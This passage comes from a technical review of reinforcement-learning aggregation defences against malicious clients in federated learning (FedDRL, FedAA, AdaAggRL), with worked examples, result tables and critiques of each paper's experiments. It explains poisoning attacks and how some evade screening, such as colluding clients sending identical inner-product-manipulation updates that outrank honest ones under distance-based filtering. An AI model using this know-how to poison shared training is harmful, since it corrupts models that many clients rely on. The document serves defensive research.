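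In the 2024 version, the reward measures how much better the agent's weights do than equal weights:

$$r = \begin{cases} c_{\text{gain}}\,(\text{Acc}_{\text{agent}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{equal}}) & \text{if } \text{Acc}_{\text{agent}} > \text{Acc}_{\text{equal}} \\ c_{\text{loss}}\,(\text{Acc}_{\text{agent}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{equal}}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Chen and colleagues don't give values for the two factors, so this example uses 100 for gains and 200 for losses. The first agent has admitted three clients with 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 examples, whose models are 52%, 70% and 68% accurate. With equal weights, the merged model scores 0.66. When the second agent tries weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, the score is 0.70, a gain of 0.04 over equal weights, and the reward is $100 \times 0.04 = 4$. When it tries FedAvg's weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which give the most weight to the weakest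 model, the score is 0.63, a loss of 0.03 against equal weights, and the reward is $200 \times (-0.03) = -6$.

As long as both factors are positive, their values don't change which weights are best. The clients' models don't change during this training, so the equal-weight accuracy is constant, and a higher accuracy always brings a higher reward. The factors affect only how strongly each trial changes the agent's networks. The same is true of the baseline, which was a "weighted average" in the 2023 version and became an equal-weight average in the revision.

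### The case for two stages

Chen and colleagues argue that a single agent would learn too slowly because its range of possible actions grows with the number of clients and it can gather experience from only one environment at a time. Splitting the task is meant to address the first problem, and running parallel copies addresses the second. Chen and colleagues compare the task to a robot learning to cook, which wastes time practising chopping and cooking if it hasn't learned to wash the vegetables properly. Likewise, an agent that sets weights while malicious models are still present spends many of its trials learning that those models are bad.

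The argument is plausible. With 15 clients, three of them malicious, random weights give the attackers 20% of the total on average. If that is enough to ruin the merged model, an agent learns little from most early trials about how to weigh the 12 honest clients against each other. Removing the attackers first makes the differences between honest clients easier to see. But the second agent's task is only slightly smaller, since it sets 12 weights instead of 15.

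Splitting the task also has a drawback, because the first agent can only admit a client or drop it. A mediocre model might lower the merged accuracy at a weight of 0.2 but raise it at 0.05. The first agent may drop that client before the second can try the smaller weight, and the second agent cannot bring it back.

Other methods screen and weigh clients at the same time. In *Defending Against Sophisticated Poisoning Attacks with RL-based Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2024), one TD3 agent scores every client, and the server excludes those that score below a cutoff. The agent in *FedMHAR* (2026) sets every client's weight in one step, based on smoothed accuracy and loss, the size of the client's gradient and its share of the data.

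Neither design requires reinforcement learning. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* reports a test on handwritten digits, without a separate screening stage, in which four of ten clients were malicious and the clients' data differed strongly. The malicious clients' learned weights fell immediately when they flipped labels or reversed their gradients, and more gradually when they planted a backdoor. *Mitigating Malicious Attacks in Federated Learning via Confidence-aware Defense* (2024) keeps the two stages but uses no agent. Its method removes the clients it identifies as malicious, then adjusts each remaining client's share of the data by a confidence score.

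Chen and colleagues neither compared FedDRL with a single agent doing both jobs nor switched off one stage at a time, so they haven't shown that two stages are better than one. They compared 1, 5, 10 and 20 agents, but those were parallel copies used to speed up training. They also acknowledge in the 2023 version that the agents need separate training for each scenario, so what the agents learn about one set of clients and attacks doesn't carry over to another.

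### Three attacks, weak models and a mixture

Chen and colleagues tested FedDRL on three sets of small images. Fashion-MNIST contains clothing in 10 classes, while CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They divided each set among 5, 10 or 15 clients so that the mix of classes varied from client to client, and ran 100 rounds. In every case, 20% of the clients were malicious.

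In the paper's attack type 1, malicious clients sent an untrained model or one they had spoiled by changing its training settings. Its accuracy was at most 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. In type 2, they trained on falsified data. For CIFAR-10, they mixed in a large proportion of CIFAR-100 images under false CIFAR-10 labels, which left their models 10% to 20% accurate. In type 3, they alternated between honest rounds and rounds in which they sent a prepared bad model.

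Two more scenarios tested how FedDRL handles weak models. Public image datasets are clean, so honest clients that train on them end up with models of similar quality. Chen and colleagues therefore limited the accuracy of one to three clients' models to between 49% and 55% on CIFAR-10. The mixed scenario had one client that always sent an untrained model, one with a low-quality model, and one that attacked in odd-numbered rounds.

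The comparison methods were FedAvg and FedProx. FedProx adds a penalty to each client's training that grows as its model moves away from the global model. It was designed to handle differences between clients' data, not attackers. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 5, 10 and 15 clients, in that order.

| Scenario | FedAvg | FedProx | FedDRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained or spoiled models (type 1) | 0.596 / 0.335 / 0.139 | 0.586 / 0.331 / 0.122 | 0.731 / 0.694 / 0.679 |
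| Falsified data (type 2) | 0.691 / 0.681 / 0.664 | 0.732 / 0.716 / 0.719 | 0.701 / 0.711 / 0.702 |
| Alternating attack (type 3) | 0.751 / 0.314 / 0.197 | 0.775 / 0.363 / 0.202 | 0.747 / 0.727 / 0.689 |
| Low-quality models | 0.705 / 0.664 / 0.602 | 0.714 / 0.652 / 0.607 | 0.725 / 0.706 / 0.698 |
| Mixed (10 and 15 clients only) | – / 0.368 / 0.348 | – / 0.308 / 0.341 | – / 0.701 / 0.698 |

FedDRL's accuracy stays between 0.679 and 0.747 in every scenario, while FedAvg's ranges from 0.139 to 0.751. The largest gap is in the first attack with 15 clients, where FedDRL reaches 0.679 and FedAvg, at 0.139, is barely better than guessing. FedDRL also has the highest accuracy under this attack on the other two datasets, although its margins on Fashion-MNIST are smaller (0.881 versus 0.776 for FedAvg with 15 clients).

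FedAvg gets much worse even though the malicious share of clients stays at 20%, because it weights clients by their number of examples. If the clients divided up CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the attackers held 15.5% of them with 5 clients, 18% with 10 and 23% with 15. When attackers send the untrained starting model every round, a combined weight of 23% pulls the global model 23% of the way back to that starting point each time. The honest clients have to reverse this loss before they can improve the model further.

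#### Where FedDRL did not win

FedProx did better than FedDRL against falsified data in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and number of clients, including all three on CIFAR-10. With 15 clients on CIFAR-10, it scored 0.719 to FedDRL's 0.702. Chen and colleagues suggest that FedProx's penalty keeps the malicious clients' models close to the global model and so makes them more accurate. That works only if the malicious clients apply the penalty, which a real attacker could leave out.

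This attack also did little damage. Even FedAvg kept an accuracy of 0.664 with 15 clients, so there was little lost accuracy for screening to recover. FedProx changes how clients train and FedDRL changes how the server merges their models, so a server could use both, but the paper doesn't test the combination.

In the alternating attack with five clients, FedDRL came last on CIFAR-10, with 0.747 against 0.751 for FedAvg and 0.775 for FedProx. Yet the discussion in the 2023 version ranks FedDRL first on all three datasets under this attack. With only one malicious client, the global model apparently had time to recover during the honest rounds.

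Chen and colleagues report one score for each setting and no repeated runs, so small differences, such as 0.716 versus 0.711, could be chance. In the alternating attack, FedAvg's accuracy swings widely between rounds, so its score depends on when it is measured. In the mixed scenario, the scores come from the end of round 100, when the alternating attacker was behaving honestly. FedAvg still reached only 0.368 with 10 clients, because another client kept sending an untrained model.

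The paper also has no run without attackers or weak models, so it doesn't compare FedDRL with FedAvg on honest clients. That comparison is needed to check the abstract's claim that FedDRL becomes more reliable "without compromising accuracy". The paper doesn't specify whether the images used to train the agents were separate from those used for the final scores. Reusing them would probably give a small advantage, since the agents choose only a short list of clients and weights, but even that could matter because several of FedDRL's leads are less than one percentage point.

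The low-quality models were meant to test the second agent. FedDRL did best on all three datasets, and its lead over FedAvg on CIFAR-10 grew from 2 points with 5 clients to almost 10 points with 15 clients. But the first agent could have produced the same result by dropping the weak clients. The paper doesn't list which clients the first agent admitted or what weights the second gave them, so it's unclear which agent produced the gain.

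### Would an accuracy threshold do as well?

Neither FedAvg nor FedProx tries to detect malicious clients, so the results show only that FedDRL is better than having no defence. That is easy to achieve when the attackers send untrained models. The obvious comparison would be with a server that tests each model on its reserved data, discards the worst and averages the rest. This simpler method would need no additional data, because FedDRL's server already measures each model's accuracy this way.

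On CIFAR-10, the attacking models were at most 20% accurate, while the low-quality models were about 50% accurate once training was under way. A 30% cutoff would separate the two groups. It would also handle the alternating attack, because the server would test the models again in every round.

A fixed 30% cutoff wouldn't work everywhere. On CIFAR-100, a harder task, it would remove all the low-quality models, which were only 19% to 23% accurate. Honest models are also inaccurate at the start of training, whatever the dataset. A relative rule, such as discarding any model with less than half the median accuracy, would adapt to both situations as long as most clients were honest. If the median were 60%, the rule would exclude an attacker at 10% and keep a weak client at 52%. But the weak client would still get its full FedAvg weight, so FedDRL's second agent might have an advantage there.

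Defences of this kind predate FedDRL. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) adapted two of them from earlier work on data poisoning. As *Beyond Denial-of-Service* (2026) describes them, one flags updates that lead to a much higher error rate on the server's validation data, and the other flags updates with a much higher loss. A combined version treats an update as malicious only if it fails both tests. *Pocket Diagnosis* (2020) removes any model whose mean squared error on the validation data reaches a fixed limit, which is 80 by default for a validation set of 100 examples.

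The best argument for an agent is that, without one, somebody has to choose these limits. *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026) calls the choice of a loss threshold "nontrivial", because the server knows neither the share of malicious clients nor how much the honest clients' data differ. Its method adds a robust aggregation rule after the filter to handle attackers that get through. An agent that learns from the merged model's accuracy doesn't need a preset threshold. But Kritharakis and colleagues also avoid a fixed loss threshold, by ranking the updates on the server's own data and using only the best performers.

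Subtler attacks would be a more informative test. *Self-Adaptive and Robust Federated Spectrum Sensing without Benign Majority for Cellular Networks* (2025) studies models that detect which radio channels are in use. When attackers targeted just one of 16 channels, its defence missed them in the early rounds, when honest models still differed widely. Once training had settled, the defence could identify them from accuracy on each separate channel. The 2019 defences also worked against only some of the attacks designed to get past robust aggregation rules. A learning agent might do better than a threshold on cases like these, but FedDRL's experiments don't include any.

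## Can an agent judge clients by the distances between their models?

FedDRL's server tests every client's model on labelled data before merging any. In FedAA, the server measures how far apart the clients' models are and tests only the merged model. *Reinforcement Learning as a Catalyst for Robust and Fair Federated Learning* (He, Chen and Zhang, 2024) first described the method under the name RFL, and AAAI published it as *FedAA* in April 2025. Its premise is that honest clients' models are probably closer to each other than to malicious clients' models.

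### A fixed screen, then learned weights

In each round the server receives a model from every client and computes the Euclidean distance between each pair, which makes 4,950 distances for 100 clients. It then adds up each client's distances to all the others:

$$d_i = \sum_j \|w_i - w_j\|$$

The server keeps the $M$% of clients with the smallest sums. In most of the experiments $M$ is 30, so 30 of 100 clients remain. Nothing up to this point involves learning. A DDPG agent then takes the remaining clients' normalised sums as its state and, as its action, assigns those clients weights that add up to one. The reward is the merged model's accuracy on a server validation set, which for the image datasets contains 100 images of each class.

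Unlike FedDRL's first agent, this one receives no model parameters, because He and colleagues think a neural network has too many. They also chose not to give it every pairwise distance, because 100 clients would mean 10,000 inputs instead of 30.

Suppose five clients send models with a single parameter:

| Client's model | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of distances | 4.7 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 15.8 |

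With $M = 60$, the server keeps the models at 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. If the agent gives them weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the global parameter becomes 1.11, whereas a plain average of all five would be 1.84. The fixed rule removed the attacker, and the agent only made a small adjustment among similar models, since any other weights would also have given a result between 1.0 and 1.2.

Moving the attacker from 5.0 to 1,000 would not help it, because each honest client's sum would rise by the same 995 and their order would not change.

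The state gives the agent little information. In the example, the clients at 1.0 and 1.2 have the same sum, so the agent can't tell that they lie on opposite sides of the middle. A place in the list also doesn't always refer to the same client, since the server may keep different clients in each round. The agent therefore can't learn which clients have been reliable in the past.

### When attackers agree and honest clients don't

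The premise fails if malicious clients send nearly identical models while honest clients, whose data differ, send models that are far apart. Let three honest clients send 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8, and two colluding clients both send 2.0:

| Client's model | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of distances | 6.0 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

With $M = 60$, the server keeps both attackers and the honest client nearest to them. It drops the client at 1.0, which is the honest average. The remaining sums are lower than in the first example, so this round looks better if low sums indicate trustworthiness.

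Real models have thousands of parameters, which gives honest clients many more ways to differ. As an extreme case, suppose six honest clients each move the global model by one unit, in directions at right angles to one another, so that any two of them end up 1.41 apart. Four attackers then use inner-product manipulation, in which colluding clients send a negative multiple of the honest average, in this case the average with its sign reversed. Each attacker is 1.22 from every honest client and 0 from the other attackers, so its distances to all other clients add up to 7.3, compared with 12.0 for an honest client.

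With $M = 30$, attackers take all three places, and the global model moves in exactly the wrong direction. The agent's reward falls, but the agent can't fix this by changing the weights, because the three models are identical and every set of weights gives the same result. Even a single attacker among ten clients would rank first in this setting, because its distances sum to 10.4, compared with 12.5 for each honest client. Honest updates usually have something in common, so real cases should be milder, but they get closer to this one as the clients' data differ more.

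Some later defences specifically target collusion. Ergisi and colleagues penalise updates that are too similar, and their method achieved acceptable accuracy on strongly non-IID data where many well-known defences failed. It works best when the server has an accurate estimate of the number of malicious clients, but they leave how to obtain that estimate to future work. *FedIDM* (2026) also targets colluding clients. It generates condensed data, a small set of examples that stands in for a larger one, and then rejects clients whose contribution is negative.

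### Three conspicuous attacks

He and colleagues' 2024 experiments don't put the premise under this kind of pressure. They use three attacks:

- In a same-value attack, the client sets every parameter to one random number, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100.
- In a sign-flipping attack, it reverses the signs of its correct message and multiplies the result by a random factor, with a standard deviation of 10 before the sign is dropped.
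- In a Gaussian attack, it draws every parameter separately, again with a standard deviation of 100.

Such models are easy to detect by distance. The network for CIFAR-10 has 62,006 parameters, so a Gaussian attacker's model lies about $100 \times \sqrt{62{,}006} \approx 25{,}000$ from any honest one. Two Gaussian attackers' models lie about 35,000 apart, farther from each other than from the honest models, whereas colluding attackers' models would lie close together.

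The honest clients' data did differ strongly, because He and colleagues split the four image datasets so that a few classes dominate most clients' data. They used 100 clients in each experiment, except on EMNIST, a set of handwritten digits and letters in 62 classes, where they used 300.

The main comparison methods are both forms of personalised federated learning, in which each client ends up with a model of its own. Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, have client $k$ train a personal model $v_k$ that balances its own loss $F_k$ against the distance to the global model $w^*$:

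$$\min_{v_k}\; F_k(v_k) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|v_k - w^*\|^2$$

With $\lambda = 0$ the client ignores the global model and trains alone. As $\lambda$ grows, its personal model approaches the global one.

Lin, Han and colleagues propose a related method, lp-proj, in *Personalized Federated Learning towards Communication Efficiency, Robustness and Fairness*. Clients send a short random projection of their models, and the penalty applies only to that projection, so the rest of each model can fit the client's own data. In one version, lp-proj-2, the penalty grows with the square of the distance, as in Ditto. In the other, lp-proj-1, it grows with the absolute distance, so a badly wrong global model pulls on a client's model no harder than a slightly wrong one.

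The table gives average accuracy on honest clients. In every row that names an attack, 40% of clients are malicious. "Alone" means each client trained only on its own data, and a star means the model collapsed.

| Dataset and attack | FedAvg | Alone | Ditto | lp-proj-2 | lp-proj-1 | FedAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 0.377 | 0.852 | 0.867 | 0.866 | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| CIFAR-10, same-value | 0.149 | 0.866 | 0.820 | 0.852 | 0.859 | 0.876 |
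| CIFAR-10, sign-flipping | * | 0.866 | * | * | 0.853 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian | 0.158 | 0.866 | 0.820 | 0.820 | 0.820 | 0.876 |
| EMNIST, none | 0.666 | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.904 | 0.901 | 0.934 |
| EMNIST, same-value | 0.059 | 0.853 | 0.509 | 0.888 | 0.888 | 0.941 |
| EMNIST, sign-flipping | * | 0.853 | * | * | 0.903 | 0.940 |
| EMNIST, Gaussian | 0.057 | 0.853 | 0.582 | 0.581 | 0.883 | 0.941 |

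FedAA has the highest accuracy in every row with an attack, and no attack lowers its accuracy. Sign-flipping sharply reduces the accuracy of Ditto and lp-proj-2, but not that of lp-proj-1. Surprisingly, on CIFAR-10, clients that trained alone (the "Alone" column) beat Ditto and both versions of lp-proj under all three attacks, and came within one percentage point of FedAA.

### Whose model gets the score?

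FedAvg reaches only 0.377 on CIFAR-10 without any attack, while a client training alone reaches 0.852. Much of the gap arises because a global model has to tell ten classes apart, but a client whose photographs are nearly all of cats and trucks can do well with a model that recognizes little else.

FedAA's score of 0.867 is therefore hard to believe for a single shared model. The FedAA paper defines robustness as average accuracy on honest clients, but doesn't state whether this is measured on the model the server sends out or on each client's model after retraining on its own data. The results suggest that the retrained models were tested.

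The best evidence comes from runs with $M = 100$, in which the server excludes no clients. With 20% of the clients sending same-value models, FedAA still scores 0.857 on CIFAR-10, against 0.120 for FedAvg. Even if the agent gave the attackers low weights, a weight of 0.001 on a model whose parameters are all 100 would shift every global parameter by 0.1, a large change for a small network. FedAA's score is close to the 0.871 that the same clients get when training alone, as one would expect if they had mostly repaired a damaged model by retraining it.

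A test on handwritten digits fits this reading. Under a same-value attack, the shared model recognised only about 65% of the 5s and 9s in the server's validation set. Its accuracy on a set with equal numbers of each digit could therefore be at most 93%, yet FedAA's reported client accuracy on digits under this attack is between 97.1% and 97.9%.

If the scores do belong to retrained models, FedAvg is a poor baseline, and clients training alone are a better one. He and colleagues highlight FedAA's lead of 4.9 percentage points over the strongest rival on CIFAR-10 when 20% of clients mount a Gaussian attack, but clients training alone reach the same 87.1% accuracy as FedAA there. Across the three attacks, with 20% or 40% of clients malicious, FedAA's advantage over training alone on CIFAR-10 ranges from zero to 1.8 points.

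The EMNIST results give much stronger support. FedAA beats clients training alone by more than 8 points under every attack. Clients could not have gained that from their own data, so the shared model must have stayed useful even with 40% of the clients malicious.

Small changes in accuracy between attack levels mean little, because the average covers only honest clients and changes when some clients become malicious and drop out of it. On CIFAR-10, clients training alone average 0.852 with no attackers and 0.871 with 20% attackers, although attackers can't affect a client that takes nothing from the server. FedAA's rise from 0.867 to 0.889 under a 20% same-value attack probably has the same cause.

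Ditto's poor results also depend on $\lambda$, which sets how strongly each client's model is pulled toward the global model. On EMNIST, Ditto falls to 0.509 under the same-value attack, but a client could get 0.853 by setting $\lambda$ to zero. In their own experiments, Li and colleagues let clients with enough validation data choose $\lambda$ and assumed that clients can tell whether an attack is strong. With half the clients sending scaled-up malicious updates on Fashion-MNIST, Ditto scored 0.873, compared with 0.876 for clients training alone and 0.275 for the undefended global model.

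### Fairness between clients

He and colleagues also want the model to work about equally well for every client. Following Li and colleagues, they call one model fairer than another if its test performance varies less from client to client. This aim conflicts with robustness because fairness methods usually give more weight to clients the model serves badly, and malicious clients look badly served too. Li and colleagues found that when 20% of clients trained on random labels, one such method scored 0.751 on Fashion-MNIST, while an ordinary global model scored 0.897.

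Accuracy usually varies more across clients under FedAA than under its rivals. On CIFAR-10 with no attack, the variance is 0.037, compared with 0.019 for Ditto and 0.021 for both versions of lp-proj. He and colleagues attribute this to the small number of clients FedAA keeps. The 5s and 9s may be an example, since clients that hold mostly one digit can have models far from the rest and rarely enter the merge. However, He and colleagues suggest improving the reward instead.

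Some of the reported variances can't be right. On one artificial dataset, FedAA has an average accuracy of 0.932 and a listed variance of 0.163. Accuracies between 0 and 1 with that average can't have a variance above $0.932 \times 0.068 \approx 0.063$. The 0.163 may be a standard deviation, but the fairness comparison on that dataset is unreliable either way.

### How many clients to keep

He and colleagues varied $M$ from 10 to 100 on CIFAR-10 under the same-value attack. With 20% of the clients malicious, the results were:

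| Clients kept ($M$) | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.879 | 0.889 | 0.894 | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.856 | 0.857 |
| Variance | 0.039 | 0.031 | 0.017 | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.059 | 0.058 |

Accuracy peaks at 90.3%, and variance is lowest, when the server keeps 80% of the clients, which is exactly the honest share. With other numbers of attackers, accuracy peaks when the server keeps 90% of the clients if 10% are malicious, 70% if 30% are, and 60% if 40% are. Keeping more honest clients improves the shared model, but accuracy falls once the server starts to include attackers.

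He and colleagues explain that the agent learns to give suspected attackers less weight. But when $M$ goes from 80 to 90, at least ten of the 90 remaining clients are attackers, and accuracy immediately falls to the level it has with no screening. The learned weights did not contain the damage, at least against an attack this large. Cutting the hidden layers of the agent's networks from 256 units to 64 had little effect on accuracy, which fell from 0.889 to 0.883 with 20% malicious clients and from 0.876 to 0.874 with 40%.

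$M$ is thus the most important setting in FedAA, and the agent doesn't control it. He and colleagues fix it in advance and prefer a low value because the number of malicious clients is unknown in practice. The sweep supports this choice. With 20% malicious clients, keeping 30% of clients scores 1.4 points below the best setting, while keeping 90% scores 4.7 points below. The damage to the shared model is probably greater, since retraining hides part of it.

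Letting the agent choose $M$ would be difficult in this design. $M$ determines the input and output sizes of the agent's networks, so changing $M$ would require different networks. To learn $M$ by trial and error, the agent would also have to try values that are too high. Because FedAA learns during real rounds, every client would then receive the poisoned model.

A low $M$ can't protect the server once attackers are in the majority. He et al. state that under strong attacks such as sign-flipping, FedAA can't handle more than 50% malicious clients, whereas lp-proj can tolerate up to 80%. Lin et al. found that only lp-proj-1 and one other method they tested still reached the desired accuracy at 80%. The two limits measure different things, because FedAA has to keep its shared model sound, while lp-proj can fall back on clients training alone. Training alone works however many other clients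 are malicious, but it leaves a client with little benefit from taking part. He et al. suggest combining an agent on the server with personal models like those of Ditto and lp-proj.

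## Can an agent judge clients by how steady their data appear?

FedAA compares clients with each other, which fails when attackers send similar updates and honest clients don't. AdaAggRL also compares each client with its own past. An honest client trains on the same data every time it takes part, so the data inferred from its updates should stay similar across rounds. An attacker's update doesn't have to come from honest training, and the data that would best explain it may change from one round to the next.

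Wang, Zhang and colleagues at Beihang University posted *Defending Against Sophisticated Poisoning Attacks with RL-based Aggregation in Federated Learning* in June 2024 and published it at AAAI in April 2025. In their method, the server reconstructs a rough imitation of each client's data from its update. The server then scores how well each imitation matches the same client's previous one and those of the other clients, and an agent decides how to turn the scores into aggregation weights.

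### Reconstructing data from an update

A client's update contains information about the data used to compute it. The simplest case is a single artificial neuron that adds up its weighted inputs and a bias. The gradient for each weight is the input multiplied by an error signal, and the gradient for the bias is the error signal itself. Suppose the inputs are two pixels with values 0.2 and 0.9, and the error signal is 0.5. The client then sends 0.10 and 0.45 for the weights and 0.5 for the bias, and anyone who divides the first two numbers by the third gets the pixels back. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* that this is exact only if a single image activates the neuron, because with several images the division returns a mixture.

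To estimate a client's images from a deep network's gradient, the server usually starts with blank or random images, computes the gradient they would have produced, and adjusts their pixels to bring that gradient closer to the client's. Researchers mostly study this method, called gradient inversion, as an attack on clients' privacy.

AdaAggRL uses an existing version known as "inverting gradients". If $w_t$ is the global model, $w_k$ the model that client $k$ returns and $\alpha$ the client's learning rate, the server first estimates the client's gradient from the change in the model:

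$$g_k = \frac{w_t - w_k}{\alpha}$$

(Wang and colleagues print the subtraction the other way round, which would reverse the gradient's sign.) It then looks for a small set $D$ of images and labels that minimises

$$1 - \cos\big(\nabla F_D,\ g_k\big) + \frac{\beta}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \text{TV}(x)$$

$\nabla F_D$ is the gradient that the images in $D$ would produce. Total variation (TV) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so this term discourages noisy images, though its factor $\beta$ is only 0.0001. The server reconstructs 16 images per client, starting from blank images and adjusting them 30 times.

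The first of a client's four scores, $S_R$, is the cosine similarity between the finished images' gradient and the client's. If it is low, the server hasn't found images that explain the update, and the other scores deserve less trust. Sixteen images are also a small sample, since each of 100 clients holds about 600 of the 60,000 training images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

### Measuring whether two sets of images are alike

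The server doesn't compare the images pixel by pixel. A pre-trained network first converts each image into a list of features, and the server then compares whole sets of features by their maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This distance relies on a kernel $k(x,y)$, a measure of similarity that is high when $x$ and $y$ are close together. For two sets $X$ and $Y$,

$$\text{MMD}^2(X,Y) = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

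where the bars denote averages over all pairs. If both sets come from the same distribution, members of different sets are about as similar as members of the same set, and the distance is close to zero.

Suppose each image has a single feature and the kernel is $e^{-(x-y)^2/2}$. The MMD between {0, 1} and an identical set is zero. For {0, 1} and {2, 3}, the average similarity is 0.80 within each set and 0.22 between them, so the squared distance is $0.80 + 0.80 - 2 \times 0.22 = 1.16$ and the MMD is 1.08. With this kernel, the MMD is also above zero for sets that have the same average but different spreads.

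AdaAggRL converts each distance $d$ into a similarity:

$$S = 2\cos\!\big(\tanh(d/2)\big) - 1$$

Distances of 0, 1 and 2 become similarities of 1, 0.79 and 0.45. However large the distance, the similarity stays above 0.08. The server calculates three of these for every client:

- $S_{cl}$ compares the client's current images with its previous ones.
- $S_{cg}$ compares its current images with the average of everyone's.
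- $S_{lg}$ compares its previous images with that average.

In the appendix's pseudocode, the client's "history" is only its last reconstruction. The server picks 10 of 100 clients per round in the experiments, so that reconstruction is typically about ten rounds old. The average includes every client in the round, so any attackers among them can shift it.

Wang and colleagues tested the idea on images (MNIST) and text (IMDB film reviews). Their charts for both show that honest clients' data stay similar from one appearance to the next, while malicious clients' data follow no clear pattern. But a client that mislabels the same images in the same way every round also has steady data, and if many clients did so, *FedAA*'s problem with colluding attackers would return. *FLShield* (2023) makes a similar objection to an earlier defence that predicts each client's next update from its past ones.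 Wang and colleagues concede in their 2024 version that AdaAggRL may struggle with attacks based on a stable distribution.

### From four scores to an aggregation weight

The agent's state consists of the four scores of every client in the round, or 40 numbers for ten clients. Its action has only five numbers, however many clients take part. Four are mixing weights $a_1, \dots, a_4$, which sum to one, and the fifth is a threshold factor $b$ between 0 and 1. Client $k$'s combined score is

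$$u_k = a_1 S_{R} + a_2 S_{cl} + a_3 S_{cg} + a_4 S_{lg}$$

With mixing weights of 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, a client with similarities of 0.70, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.45 gets a combined score of 0.40. The server normalises the combined scores and multiplies the highest by $b$ to get a cutoff. It then gives every client at or below the cutoff a weight of zero.

Suppose three clients have combined scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, and $b = 0.6$. The cutoff is $0.6 \times 0.95 = 0.57$, so the third client is excluded. The other two share the total weight in proportion to their scores, which gives them 0.51 and 0.49.

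This design keeps the action space from growing with the number of clients. It also lets the agent choose how many clients to exclude, which He and colleagues fix in advance in FedAA. But the same five numbers apply to every client, so the agent can't learn to treat a particular client as untrustworthy. It also can't reject every client unless $b$ is exactly 1, because otherwise the client with the highest score passes.

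A counter $h_k$ gives the server some memory of past suspicion. It starts at zero, rises by one whenever client $k$ falls below the cutoff, and drops by one, though never below zero, whenever the client passes. The server then merges the models:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{v_k}{\lambda^{h_k}}\, w_k$$

Here $v_k$ is the client's weight after the cutoff and $\lambda \ge 1$ sets the severity of the penalty. Suppose $\lambda = 2$ (Wang and colleagues don't give their value), and the second client in the example has failed its last three checks. Passing the current check lowers its counter from 3 to 2, so the server divides its weight by four. The client needs two more passes to regain its full weight, which takes about 20 rounds if it participates in one round out of ten.

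#### Weights that don't add up

As printed, the weights no longer sum to one after the cutoff and the penalty. In the example, normalising the three scores by their sum gives 0.42, 0.40 and 0.18. Removing the third client reduces the total to 0.82, and dividing the second client's weight by four reduces it to 0.52. Because the server merges whole models rather than updates, a parameter that both remaining clients set to 1.0 would become 0.52 in the global model.

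Neither the formula nor the pseudocode rescales the weights afterwards. Even without the penalty, multiplying a parameter by 0.82 in each of ten rounds would shrink it to 14% of its original value if training didn't restore it. AdaAggRL's reported accuracy is high and steady, so the experiments' code probably does rescale the weights. In the example, rescaling would give the first client 0.81 and the second 0.19.

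#### Where the reward and the practice come from

The reward is the fall in loss from one global model to the next, as in GAAvernor. GAAvernor's server measures this loss on its own small test set, but Wang and colleagues define it as a weighted average of the clients' losses on their local data. They don't explain how the server, which doesn't have that data, would calculate the average.

The server could ask clients to report their losses, but malicious clients could lie. It could use its own clean data, but Wang and colleagues claim that not needing such data is an advantage of AdaAggRL over FLTrust. Most likely, the losses come from simulation. Wang and colleagues write that the agent learns in a simulated environment, where the loss would be easy to compute, and a trained agent can set weights without further rewards. In that case, somebody still needs data realistic enough to simulate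 the clients.

The agent uses TD3 with a discount factor of 0.99. The appendix describes its training against one of the four test attacks, a policy learned by reinforcement learning, which Li, Sun and Zheng developed in *Learning to Attack Federated Learning*. Wang and colleagues first trained this attack against other defences, then trained a temporary version of AdaAggRL to resist it. They retrained the attack against that version, then adapted AdaAggRL to the improved attack and measured the result, without retraining the attack against the final defence. For the other three attacks, they don't say whether the agent trained on each one separately or encountered any of them for the first time in the test.

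### Accuracy under four attacks

In the main experiments, 20 of the 100 clients were malicious and training ran for 500 rounds. In the uneven split of MNIST, half of each client's images show one digit and the rest are divided among the other nine. This imbalance is milder than the one in FedAA's experiments.

Besides the learned attack, Wang and colleagues used inner-product manipulation, local model poisoning and explicit boosting. In local model poisoning, the attackers find a harmful update by solving an optimisation problem each round. In explicit boosting, they train the model to make chosen misclassifications and scale up the resulting update. Each cell below gives accuracy on unevenly split MNIST, then on CIFAR-10. The clipped median applies norm clipping before taking the median.

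| Method | Inner-product manipulation | Local model poisoning | Explicit boosting | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.945 / 0.731 | 0.103 / 0.102 | 0.097 / 0.448 | 0.156 / 0.090 |
| Clipped median | 0.948 / 0.736 | 0.920 / 0.605 | 0.947 / 0.709 | 0.425 / 0.115 |
| Norm clipping | 0.958 / 0.659 | 0.099 / 0.139 | 0.787 / 0.100 | 0.490 / 0.085 |
| Krum | 0.761 / 0.703 | 0.926 / 0.728 | 0.927 / 0.724 | 0.156 / 0.090 |
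| FLTrust | 0.941 / 0.671 | 0.941 / 0.731 | 0.949 / 0.579 | 0.438 / 0.645 |
| AdaAggRL | 0.962 / 0.750 | 0.960 / 0.758 | 0.961 / 0.745 | 0.956 / 0.753 |

AdaAggRL has the highest accuracy in every column. Against the first three attacks, it leads the best rival by less than three percentage points, but the best rival changes with the attack, and a server's operator doesn't know which attack to expect. AdaAggRL's accuracy varies by at most 1.3 points across the four attacks on any dataset, including two others, Fashion-MNIST and EMNIST.

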